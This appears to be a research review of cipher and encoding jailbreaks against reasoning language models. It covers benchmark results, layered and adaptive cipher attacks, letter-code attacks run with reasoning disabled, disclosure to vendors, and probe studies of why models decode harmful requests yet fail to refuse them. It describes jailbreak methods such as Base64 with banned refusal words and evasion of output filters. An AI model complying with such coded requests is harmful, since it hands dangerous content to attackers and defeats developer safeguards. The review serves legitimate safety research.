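### How much more robust the first reasoning models were

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted the jailbreaks in the StrongREJECT benchmark better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The announcement shows this comparison only as a chart, but OpenAI's system card for o3-mini (2025) gives figures for two smaller reasoning models.

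For each request, the safety score covers only the tenth of the jailbreak techniques that drew the most harmful answers. With 20 techniques, that means two. If those two answers score 0.8 and 0.6 for harmfulness, their average is 0.7 and the model's safety score for that request is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A model that resists most techniques but fails badly on a few therefore can't earn a good score.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
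|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT safety score (1 is best) | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Safety score on jailbreaks written by human testers (1 is best) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Average attack success rate in a public contest | 4.0% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

The reasoning models did far better than GPT-4o on StrongREJECT, but about the same on the two tests where people wrote the attacks. The full o1 model did better in the contest, at 1.9%. StrongREJECT applies a fixed list of published techniques, including Base64 and ROT13, whereas people in a contest can change their approach after each failure.

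The contest is also a poor test of coded attacks. An attack counted as a success only if both OpenAI's moderation service and a second classifier flagged the answer as harmful. The moderation service missed nearly every coded request in the CIFR benchmark, so an answer left in code would probably not have counted.

The improvement on StrongREJECT does not have to come from decoding either. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), o1 also gave safe answers to 92% of a difficult set of harmful requests, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. A model that refuses more reliably in general will also refuse more jailbreaks, whether or not they are encoded.

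The blogger thezvi thought the results were good but noted in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models without this kind of reasoning. He expected new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

### OpenAI's test of o3 and Claude 4

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its results as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Its jailbreak test applied about 20 techniques to each of 60 harmful questions. The companies had relaxed some of the filters around the models, so the results mainly reflect the models' own refusals.

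The reasoning models o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without reasoning first, were clearly weaker, and even light disguises and encodings sometimes got past them. Base64 prompts made up much of what still succeeded against o3, along with a few translations into rare languages and some combinations of techniques. Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak also occasionally succeeded against the two Claude models, but rephrasing the request in ordinary English as a question about the past worked best against them.

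One of the successful attacks on o3 closely resembles the combinations that Wei and colleagues built in 2023. The prompt encodes the request in Base64, forbids common refusal words and requires a cheerful opening. o3 answered with a list of four-word fragments on how to defend poaching to a relative, which is far less serious than the weapons questions in other tests. But o3 could read Base64 and had been trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, so reasoning did not guarantee a refusal even for one of the best-known encodings.

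The automatic judge made many mistakes, especially on the Claude models, whose refusals were often less blunt. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that the judge's mistakes caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models. It also found that the Claude models sometimes resisted requests in rare languages only because they did not understand them.

More reasoning did not always make a model safer. In a separate test that involved no codes, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor and withhold the answer from a simulated student who argued for it. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did better than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, which suggests that the length of a model's reasoning is not a reliable measure of its safety.

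### Several ciphers at once

In 2024, Handa and colleagues found that applying two codes to the same request nearly doubled their success against GPT-4o, but they did not test models trained to reason before answering. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, tested several such models with requests that were encoded in up to six layers and placed inside a fictional story. They used 125 harmful requests, had GPT-4o mini judge the answers, and checked by hand every answer it flagged.

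The table gives success rates on three of the models. The adaptive version of the attack chose each new combination of codes based on its earlier failures.

| Attack | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0% | 0% | 52.8% |
| ROT13 | 3.2% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Caesar cipher | 7.2% | 0.8% | 54.4% |
| Handa and colleagues' layered codes | 20.8% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Up to six layers, chosen at random | 68.8% | 65.6% | 96.8% |
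| Up to six layers, adaptive | 80.8% | 85.6% | 100% |

The adaptive attack also succeeded on 84.8% of requests against o1-mini, and on 79.2% or 100% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, depending on the safety setting.

Single familiar codes had very low success rates against o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for o4-mini this is partly because of how the researchers chose the requests. They started with 1,583 requests and tried nine single ciphers on o4-mini. Each cipher succeeded on between 15% and 27% of the requests, and 81% of the requests got through in at least one cipher. The researchers then took the 125 final requests from the 296 that o4-mini had rejected every time. The scores for Claude are better evidence because the researchers did not choose the requests by testing them on Claude, though requests that one company's model always rejects are probably difficult for other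 models too.

The high scores for layered ciphers are more impressive because the selected requests were the hardest in the collection. However, the layered attack could try several combinations on each request and needed only one to succeed, so some of its advantage over a single fixed code comes from repeated attempts, as with bijection learning.

### Decoding the request is not enough

Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered the original request. The table shows the results for one to three randomly chosen layers.

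| Layers | Requests decoded | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 53.6% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 65.6% |

Claude decoded nearly every request with either one or two layers of encoding, but it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests with one layer and more than half with two. Both conditions included the fictional story, so the story alone can't explain the difference. Claude evidently could recover the plaintext and still fail to apply its safety training. This is a problem for the simplest argument for reasoning as a defence, which assumes that a model will refuse a harmful request once it has the plaintext.

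Part of the effect depended on the prompt's layout. When the researchers changed the layout but kept the same codes, the success rate rose from 1.6% to 19.8% with a single layer and only from 65.6% to 69.2% with three. Extra layers still gave a large advantage, but after this small change the models no longer resisted nearly all single-layer attacks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with its reasoning on or off, which allows a direct comparison. Reasoning made the model safer against one layer but more vulnerable to two or more. Attack success peaked at two layers without reasoning and reached a higher peak at three layers with it. Beyond the peak, the model increasingly failed to decode the request. The curve has the same shape as the one for bijection learning, and reasoning seems to shift it towards harder codes, because a model that reasons can follow instructions it would otherwise fail to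 follow.

The comparison comes from a single model and does not show that reasoning models are generally worse at resisting layered ciphers. The adaptive attack succeeded on 84.0% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no separate reasoning mode, and on 85.6% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Prompts that had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed on other models, succeeding 34.3% of the time on o4-mini and 58.1% on DeepSeek-R1.

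### Reasoning without matching safety training

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, answered about half of the requests even when they were in Base64 or a Caesar cipher. Its developers had found a similar weakness to jailbreaks in general. The table, from the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares R1 with o1 and DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that does not reason first.

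| Model | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |

Both o1 and R1 reason before they answer, but jailbreaks raised o1's rate of unsafe answers by 3 percentage points and R1's by 61. Under attack, o1's refusal rate rose from 50.4% to 79.8%, while R1's fell from 5.6% to 1.9%. Reasoning therefore did not protect R1. DeepSeek's researchers attribute much of the difference between open and closed models to the filters that companies run around closed ones, and they advise anyone who offers an open model to the public to add similar filters. Such filters may explain some of o1's advantage, so the table does not isolate the effect of OpenAI's training.

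Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained on harmless mathematics or programming problems sometimes used their reasoning to justify answering harmful requests, for instance by assuming that the user had a good reason to ask. These requests were in plain language, but encoding them would not protect such a model, because it could justify answering in the same way after decoding them.

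OpenAI's method deals with this by training models to refer to safety rules when they reason. But o4-mini, one of the models OpenAI trained this way, still gave harmful answers to most of the hardest requests under the layered attack.

### Letter codes with reasoning switched off

An attacker can also try to avoid the reasoning. Many companies let customers turn it off through the API, because reasoning takes time and costs money. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) taught models letter codes in the prompt, with reasoning off, and sent them harmful requests in those codes.

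The table gives the number of harmful answers in five samples.

| Model | Dispersion (letters changed) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 or more | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 20 or more | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 4 of 5, with little detail |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5, with another jailbreak added | 20 | 5 of 5 |

The attack failed on three smaller or older models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. They did not refuse, but their answers were vague, unrelated to the request or gibberish.

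With reasoning on, the models decoded the messages into English and drafted their answers in English. Rivasseau reports that this was enough to stop the attack from getting past the models' own refusals, which is why the experiments turned reasoning off. The paper gives no success rates with reasoning on, so it doesn't show how much reasoning helped. But the choice to turn it off is some evidence that reasoning protects against a letter code used alone, which agrees with the results for one layer on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

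Five samples are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At the 95% confidence level, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of 48% to 100%, four out of five with 28% to 99%, and one out of five with 1% to 72%. The last two ranges overlap so much that the results hardly separate Claude Sonnet 4.5 from GPT-5.5.

More samples of the same request would narrow these ranges but not show how well the attack works on other requests. Most of the results concern one request about explosives, whereas Huang, Li and Tang used 320 requests on each model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Rivasseau chose the six changed letters to disguise a particular word in that request, so the result may not hold even for a similar question. That model's answers also tended to break off early, and Rivasseau calls the attack on it a proof of concept.

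The combined attack on GPT-5.5 used a known jailbreak that leads up to a request gradually over several messages. Rivasseau tested it on that jailbreak's standard task, which is milder than the other requests, and GPT-5.5 framed its answer as history. The paper does not report how often the same jailbreak succeeds on GPT-5.5 in plain English, so the five successes don't show that the code helped.

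However, GPT-5.5's refusals in code were longer than the usual short sentence and offered historical background or a harmless alternative. Rivasseau takes this as a sign that the code weakened the model's safety training without defeating it. But OpenAI's newer models may also refuse plain requests in this more helpful style, and a comparison would be needed to tell.

### What the experiment adds

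Rivasseau presents the attack as new and suggests that nobody found it earlier because models were too weak. The paper relies on Yuan and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that ciphers missing from the training data cannot work, and it does not cite *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*. That study succeeded with random letter codes in 2024, even on GPT-4o mini, which is older than any of the models that produced gibberish in Rivasseau's tests. In the 2024 study, Huang, Li and Tang changed only 8 letters on the OpenAI models and supplied long passages as practice, so the failures on GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may reflect the particular codes and lessons that Rivasseau used.

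The experiment extends the earlier work by showing that letter codes could still get harmful answers from some models released in 2025, after developers had had time to respond to bijection learning. It also suggests that newer models need less teaching. Claude Sonnet 4 could use a new code after receiving the whole table at once, with at most a few examples, whereas the prompts for bijection learning ran to tens of thousands of tokens. Shorter prompts make the attack cheaper to run and give filters less to recognise.

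The answers still contained spelling mistakes from faulty encoding. Rivasseau found the answers easy enough to read, but notes that such mistakes would spoil computer code. No one checked whether the answers were correct, so the experiment shows little about how useful they would be.

Rivasseau also claims that the attack gets past the companies' filters because they treat the messages as nonsense. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect on refusals. The experiment did not test whether the filters would have blocked the same requests in plain English, and Anthropic's published filters concentrate on a few subjects, so a request may have passed because no filter covered its subject rather than because it was in code. Rivasseau proposes countering the attack with a classifier that flags attempts at covert communication, harmful or not. Anthropic's filters had included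 a rule of this kind since early 2025, though Rivasseau proposes responding to a flag with something milder than a ban.

### Disclosure, and reasoning that users cannot turn off

Rivasseau reported the attack to all three companies in the spring of 2026 and withheld the code. OpenAI replied within days and passed the findings to the responsible teams. Google did not reply to two reports sent on 20 May, but by 5 June Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter, less detailed answers. Anthropic gave no meaningful response to messages sent to its user-safety address in April and May. Rivasseau then wrote to individual researchers at the company, one of whom promised to pass a detailed report to the right teams.

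The report to Anthropic stressed that the easiest fix would be to make reasoning compulsory. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which returns an error if a customer tries to turn reasoning off. Rivasseau would like to think the report contributed to this change, but offers no evidence. Anthropic may have had other reasons, since reasoning also improves a model's work.

Rivasseau expects Fable 5 and later Claude models to be mostly safe from this version of the attack, but did not test them. The attack depended on the model answering without reasoning first, which compulsory reasoning prevents. Compulsory reasoning might not stop layered ciphers, which worked better against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on than off. It also makes simple requests more expensive, which is presumably why companies made reasoning optional.

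Rivasseau warns that coded messages would still pass the filters if reasoning were compulsory. This holds only for filters that read just the user's message and the final answer. A monitor that also reads the model's reasoning could catch some of the cases in which a model decodes a harmful request correctly and then answers it anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring the model's full chain of thought in the company's own use of Astra.

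### Tests of models from 2026

*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026), the largest of the recent tests, covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. Three judge models re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Static obfuscation, which usually means fixed disguises such as Base64 or leetspeak, almost never worked. The successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. The best of them, a search through many rewordings, eventually succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests, or about 900.

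This fits the earlier evidence that developers have largely dealt with familiar codes used alone. It is weaker evidence about attacks that change between attempts, such as inventing a new letter table each time or adding layers until something works.

Results for the newest Claude models also depend on which version the testers use. According to Anthropic's system card (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional protection against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If a coded request about biology fails on Fable, the model may have refused it or one of these safeguards may have been triggered. A tester would have to distinguish these causes to learn whether safety training now covers codes.

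OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, including over long conversations, based on its own tests and attacks by outside testers. The improvement over long conversations is relevant to gradual jailbreaks like the one Rivasseau combined with the code on GPT-5.5. The refusal rate OpenAI gives for Astra covers cybersecurity jailbreaks as a whole, so codes could account for many of the remaining failures or none.

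These tests do not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and the only open-weight reasoning model tested is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused almost every request in one layer of code but answered most of those in three. Neither the improvement in earlier models nor the newest models' ability to read more codes is therefore a reliable guide to whether the newest models are safe from coded requests.

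## Why coded requests work: two explanations compared

A model can decode a harmful request and still not refuse it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did when requests had two layers of encoding. One explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that the model learned to read the code but never learned to refuse harmful requests written in it. The other, computational overload, is that working in the code leaves the model too little capacity to recognise harm. Developers would need to broaden safety training if the first explanation is right, and give the model more computation or less to do at once if the second is.

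### What each explanation predicts

Mismatched generalisation is most plausible if safety training weakens gradually, but faster than the model's other abilities, as text becomes less familiar. The cipher that Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4, for instance, weakened its refusals without removing them. Huang, Li and Tang credit the explanation to *Jailbroken* and to Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's 2023 paper on implicit inference, the idea that a model infers from the prompt what kind of task it faces. That idea suggests that a model may treat a coded request as a decoding exercise and not apply the refusals it learned in fine-tuning.

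According to the computational overload explanation, the model misses the harm in a coded request because it has too much else to do. It has to translate in both directions, compose an answer and judge whether the request is harmful. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so these tasks could compete for it.

Rivasseau combines the two ideas. Developers teach a model to follow instructions before they teach it to refuse, and Rivasseau suggests that a task that is hard and unfamiliar enough stops the model from refusing but leaves it helpful. The order of training is a reason to suspect that refusals are more fragile, but the experiments did not test this.

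| | Mismatched generalisation | Computational overload |
|---|---|---|
| Easy codes | Succeed unless safety training covers them | Mostly fail |
| Hard codes | Succeed while the model can read them | Succeed most just before the model stops coping |
| Stronger models | Can use more codes, each a possible gap | Resist old codes but become vulnerable to harder ones |
| Safety training in one code | Fixes that code and perhaps similar ones | Helps little unless it makes the code easier |
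| Time to reason | Helps if the model writes out the plaintext | Helps by adding computation |

### Checking the predictions against earlier results

Letter codes work best at middling difficulty, as the overload explanation predicts. But mismatched generalisation also predicts a peak, because changing more letters makes the text less like the safety training data, which helps the attack until the model can't read the text. The difficulty at which refusals start to fail would better distinguish the two explanations. If overload is the cause, that point should move to harder codes as models improve, whereas if mismatched generalisation is the cause, it should depend on how the text looks and what the safety training covered.

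Rivasseau's results suggest that disguising the request may matter more than the effort of decoding it. The standard list of letter swaps began with the most common letters, so six pairs changed roughly half the letters in an English sentence. Claude Sonnet 4 first gave five harmful answers out of five at seven pairs, about the point where the list disguised the most revealing word in the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave four harmful answers out of five with just three pairs chosen to hide that word, and three pairs take little effort to decode. However, Gemini 3 Flash needed ten pairs from the standard list, and Rivasseau's samples were very small.

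The loss of general ability supports the overload explanation, since it shows that codes use up something other tasks need, but recognising harm may not need much of it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks damaged recall less than reasoning, and noticing that a request is about explosives seems closer to recall. The average loss on their recall benchmark was 12%, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 47% of requests in a single random code. This comparison is rough because the models and codes differed, and because a model is directly prompted to answer an exam question but has to check for harm unprompted.

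The success of Base64 in 2023 favours mismatched generalisation, though Base64 wasn't easy for the models of the time. Handa and colleagues' later results are better evidence, because GPT-4o read word substitution about as well as Base64 and ROT13 but refused requests written in it less often. Overload could explain this only if word substitution took the most work to decode, and it probably takes the least. Safety training that covered Base64 and ROT13 but not word substitution would easily explain the difference.

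The GPT-4 model that Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned could recognise the harm in its own coded answers, which rules out simple inability as the explanation. It doesn't rule out overload, because judging a finished answer is a single task and the model had been trained extensively on the cipher.

When reasoning restores a model's refusals, the result fits both explanations, because reasoning provides both extra computation and the plaintext. Neither explanation, in its simple form, predicts that reasoning would make Claude 3.7 Sonnet more vulnerable to requests with two or more layers of encoding.

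### Recognising harm and acting on it

A harmful answer looks the same whether the model missed the harm or noticed it and answered anyway. To tell these apart, researchers examine the model's activations. They average the activations for harmful requests (μ_H) and for harmless ones (μ_N), and take the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

A new request with activations h then gets a harm score of h · v. Suppose a tiny model has two activations, and the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1). The direction v is (1, 0), so a request with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 3 than to the harmless average's score of 1.

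If overload prevents a model from recognising harm, harmful coded requests should get about the same harm scores as harmless ones. A high harm score without a refusal suggests that the model recognised the harm but had not learned to act on it in coded text.

Most of this research uses foreign languages instead of codes. A model learns a language from real text and does not have to decode it letter by letter, so the comparison is imperfect. But like codes, rare languages appear little in safety training, and the model may understand them poorly.

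*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a direction taken from one language controls refusals in others, but that models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in many non-English languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, dispute that weak separation is the main problem. They tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in common languages and 43.9% in rare ones, yet harm scores still separated harmful from harmless requests well in most languages. The scores were lower in rare languages, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which the models refuse. Adding the harm direction to the activations restored many refusals.

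That result may overstate how well the models recognised harm. The harmless requests in the original dataset came from a general instruction collection, so a score could separate the two groups partly by topic. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) made the test harder by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording and length. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, probes still detected harm that the models failed to act on. In Yoruba and Zulu, detection fell close to chance in the later layers, which suggests that the models had largely stopped representing the harm itself.

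Ifebi and colleagues also tested requests written in an alphabet the language doesn't normally use, which resembles a letter code. Korean requests in Latin letters got past Llama 3.1 8B 99% of the time, but that figure counts every answer that was not a refusal, so it may include some where the model misunderstood the request. The researchers believe that the change of alphabet destroys the model's representation of harm, but their main probe results cover only ordinary translation.

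Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, suggest how a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. In Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages, the harm direction was nearly the same in every language in the middle layers, but the late layers that produce the refusal used almost entirely different parts of the network for each language. Adding the harm direction once had no lasting effect. Adding it again at every token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A model might likewise recognize the harm in a coded request but fail to trigger the later steps that produce a refusal, though Kompella and Mahajan did not test codes.

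### Evidence from inside models that use codes

A model that has learned a code well seems to process the meaning of coded text in ordinary language. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT13 about harmless questions, such as the capital of the state where a famous person was born. They converted the model's activations at each layer into the word they most resembled. In the middle-to-late layers, this was often the English word the model was about to write in ROT13. If a harmful request is written in a code the model has learned well, its meaning should therefore also be available inside the model.

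Sel and colleagues' probes, which they trained only on plain text, support this better than Youstra and colleagues' CIFR probes, which may have responded to the code itself. When Youstra and colleagues pushed a model's activations along the directions their probes had found, the model answered a harmful request in plain English. Aziz and colleagues, however, got more refusals by adding their harm direction. The CIFR directions may therefore represent something other than the recognition of harm, although the published example covers only one request.

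Two further results come from models that had no special training in the codes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes removing the weights most responsible for harmful answers. In one of the models tested, Qwen2.5-14B, this cut the share of clearly harmful answers to Base64 requests from 20.9% to 2.0%. The model evidently used much of the same machinery for harmful answers whether or not the request was in code. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) compares how often models decode harmless and harmful text in easy ciphers. Claude's score for exact decoding fell from 71% on harmless text to 46% on harmful instructions, apparently because it refused some of them, while GPT-4o's fell by only six points. Claude, at least, often detected the harm while decoding.

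Evidence of this kind is easy to misread. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, under 19 encodings. An ordinary significance test suggested that probes could detect harm under 17 encodings in one filter and 12 in the other. Llama Guard seemed to recognise harm in 77% of requests in one Caesar cipher while blocking none, even though the model it was built from could not decode that cipher at all. Taken at face value, this result would have strongly supported mismatched generalisation.

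The probe had probably picked up superficial features of the text, such as length, which differed between harmful and harmless requests. It could also recognise individual requests from its training data. After the researchers controlled for such problems, only three encodings remained for one filter and four for the other, and none was a true cipher. The clearest remaining failure came from inserting invisible characters between letters. One filter recognised but did not block about 8 in 100 of these harmful requests, and the other about 7 in 100. The experiment does not show whether the filters recognised the harm in requests written in true ciphers.

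### When refusals stop tracking harm

A high refusal rate does not prove that a model has recognised harm either. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on harmful and harmless requests whose letters had been swapped for lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". It measured the harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a gap of 82 percentage points. With the lookalike letters it refused 99% of both, so the gap was zero.

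Most of Llama's loss came from the surrounding prompt, which said the text was encoded. With that prompt, the model refused 83% of harmless requests even when they were written in ordinary letters. Decoding effort can't explain those refusals, because there was nothing to decode. On Qwen2.5 7B, the changed letters caused the loss and the prompt made almost no difference, so one model's result may not hold for another.

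Zhang and colleagues also followed an open model, Tülu 3, through three published stages of training. Its harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 with lookalike letters, so ordinary training helped about equally with both and left the difference between them almost unchanged. Mismatched generalisation can explain this as training that transfers only partly to disguised text, and overload can explain it as a difficulty that training doesn't remove. Training a model on refusals in the code itself would be a better test of the two explanations.

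### Different causes at different levels of difficulty

Both explanations could be right, but for different codes. When a model reads a code fluently, it probably represents the request as harmful but may not have learned to refuse requests written in that code. When it can barely use the code, it may also represent the harm less clearly. If the code is harder still, the model cannot read the request. In an example from *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), Mistral 7B's output stated that the model had decoded a harmful Base64 request, then gave a recipe for tomato sauce.

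The language studies fit this pattern, since harm was still detectable in moderately rare languages but much less so in the rarest. Aziz and colleagues also found both kinds of failure after adjusting the models to refuse more. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures occurred because their detector missed the harm. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the detector had caught the harm and the method had added the harm direction.

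However, a model can represent harm poorly for reasons other than overload. A model with computation to spare may still represent harm poorly in Yoruba because it has seen little Yoruba. To support the overload explanation, researchers would have to show that the same model recognises more harm in the same code when it has less other work to do. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is therefore stronger at present, particularly for codes that models read well.

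### An experiment that could separate them

An experiment could hold the code fixed and vary safety training and spare computation separately. Researchers would use a few letter tables of equal dispersion to encode pairs of harmful and harmless requests, similar in topic and length, and give them to an open model. They would measure the harm gap and count how many requests the model decoded correctly.

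| Change | Expected if mismatch dominates | Expected if overload dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Train refusals in the same code | Harm gap largely recovers | Small gain |
| Train on harmless text in the same code | Small gain | Larger gain, as the code takes less effort |
| Add computation without writing the plaintext | Little change | Harm gap largely recovers |
| Keep the request in plain text but add a demanding side task | Refusals hold | Refusals weaken |

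The harmless training is an essential control, because examples of refusals in code also give the model practice in reading it. Suppose the harm gap is 80 points in plain text and 30 in code. If refusal training raises the coded gap to 75 and an equal amount of harmless practice raises it to only 35, narrow safety training is the main problem. If harmless practice alone raises it to 70, the effort of using the code is probably more important. The researchers should also test the refusal-trained model on new tables, to see whether its refusals extend to other codes.

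Ordinary reasoning would not work as the extra computation, since the model would write out the plaintext. The researchers could have it produce meaningless filler tokens before it answers, but a model may need training to use them, so a failure to improve would prove little. The side task avoids this problem. The model might have to sort a list of words alphabetically while answering a plain request, with the list long enough to lower its exam scores as much as the code does. If it still refused harmful requests as usual, overload would be a poor explanation of why that code works.

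Repeating the experiment at several levels of dispersion would test whether the cause changes with difficulty. If it does, training the model to refuse should help most when the code changes few letters, and extra computation should help most near the point where the model can no longer understand the request. Probes could show whether the harm score recovers along with the refusals. For this to work, researchers would need to train the probes on plain text, test them on new requests, and compare the results with those from a code the model cannot read.
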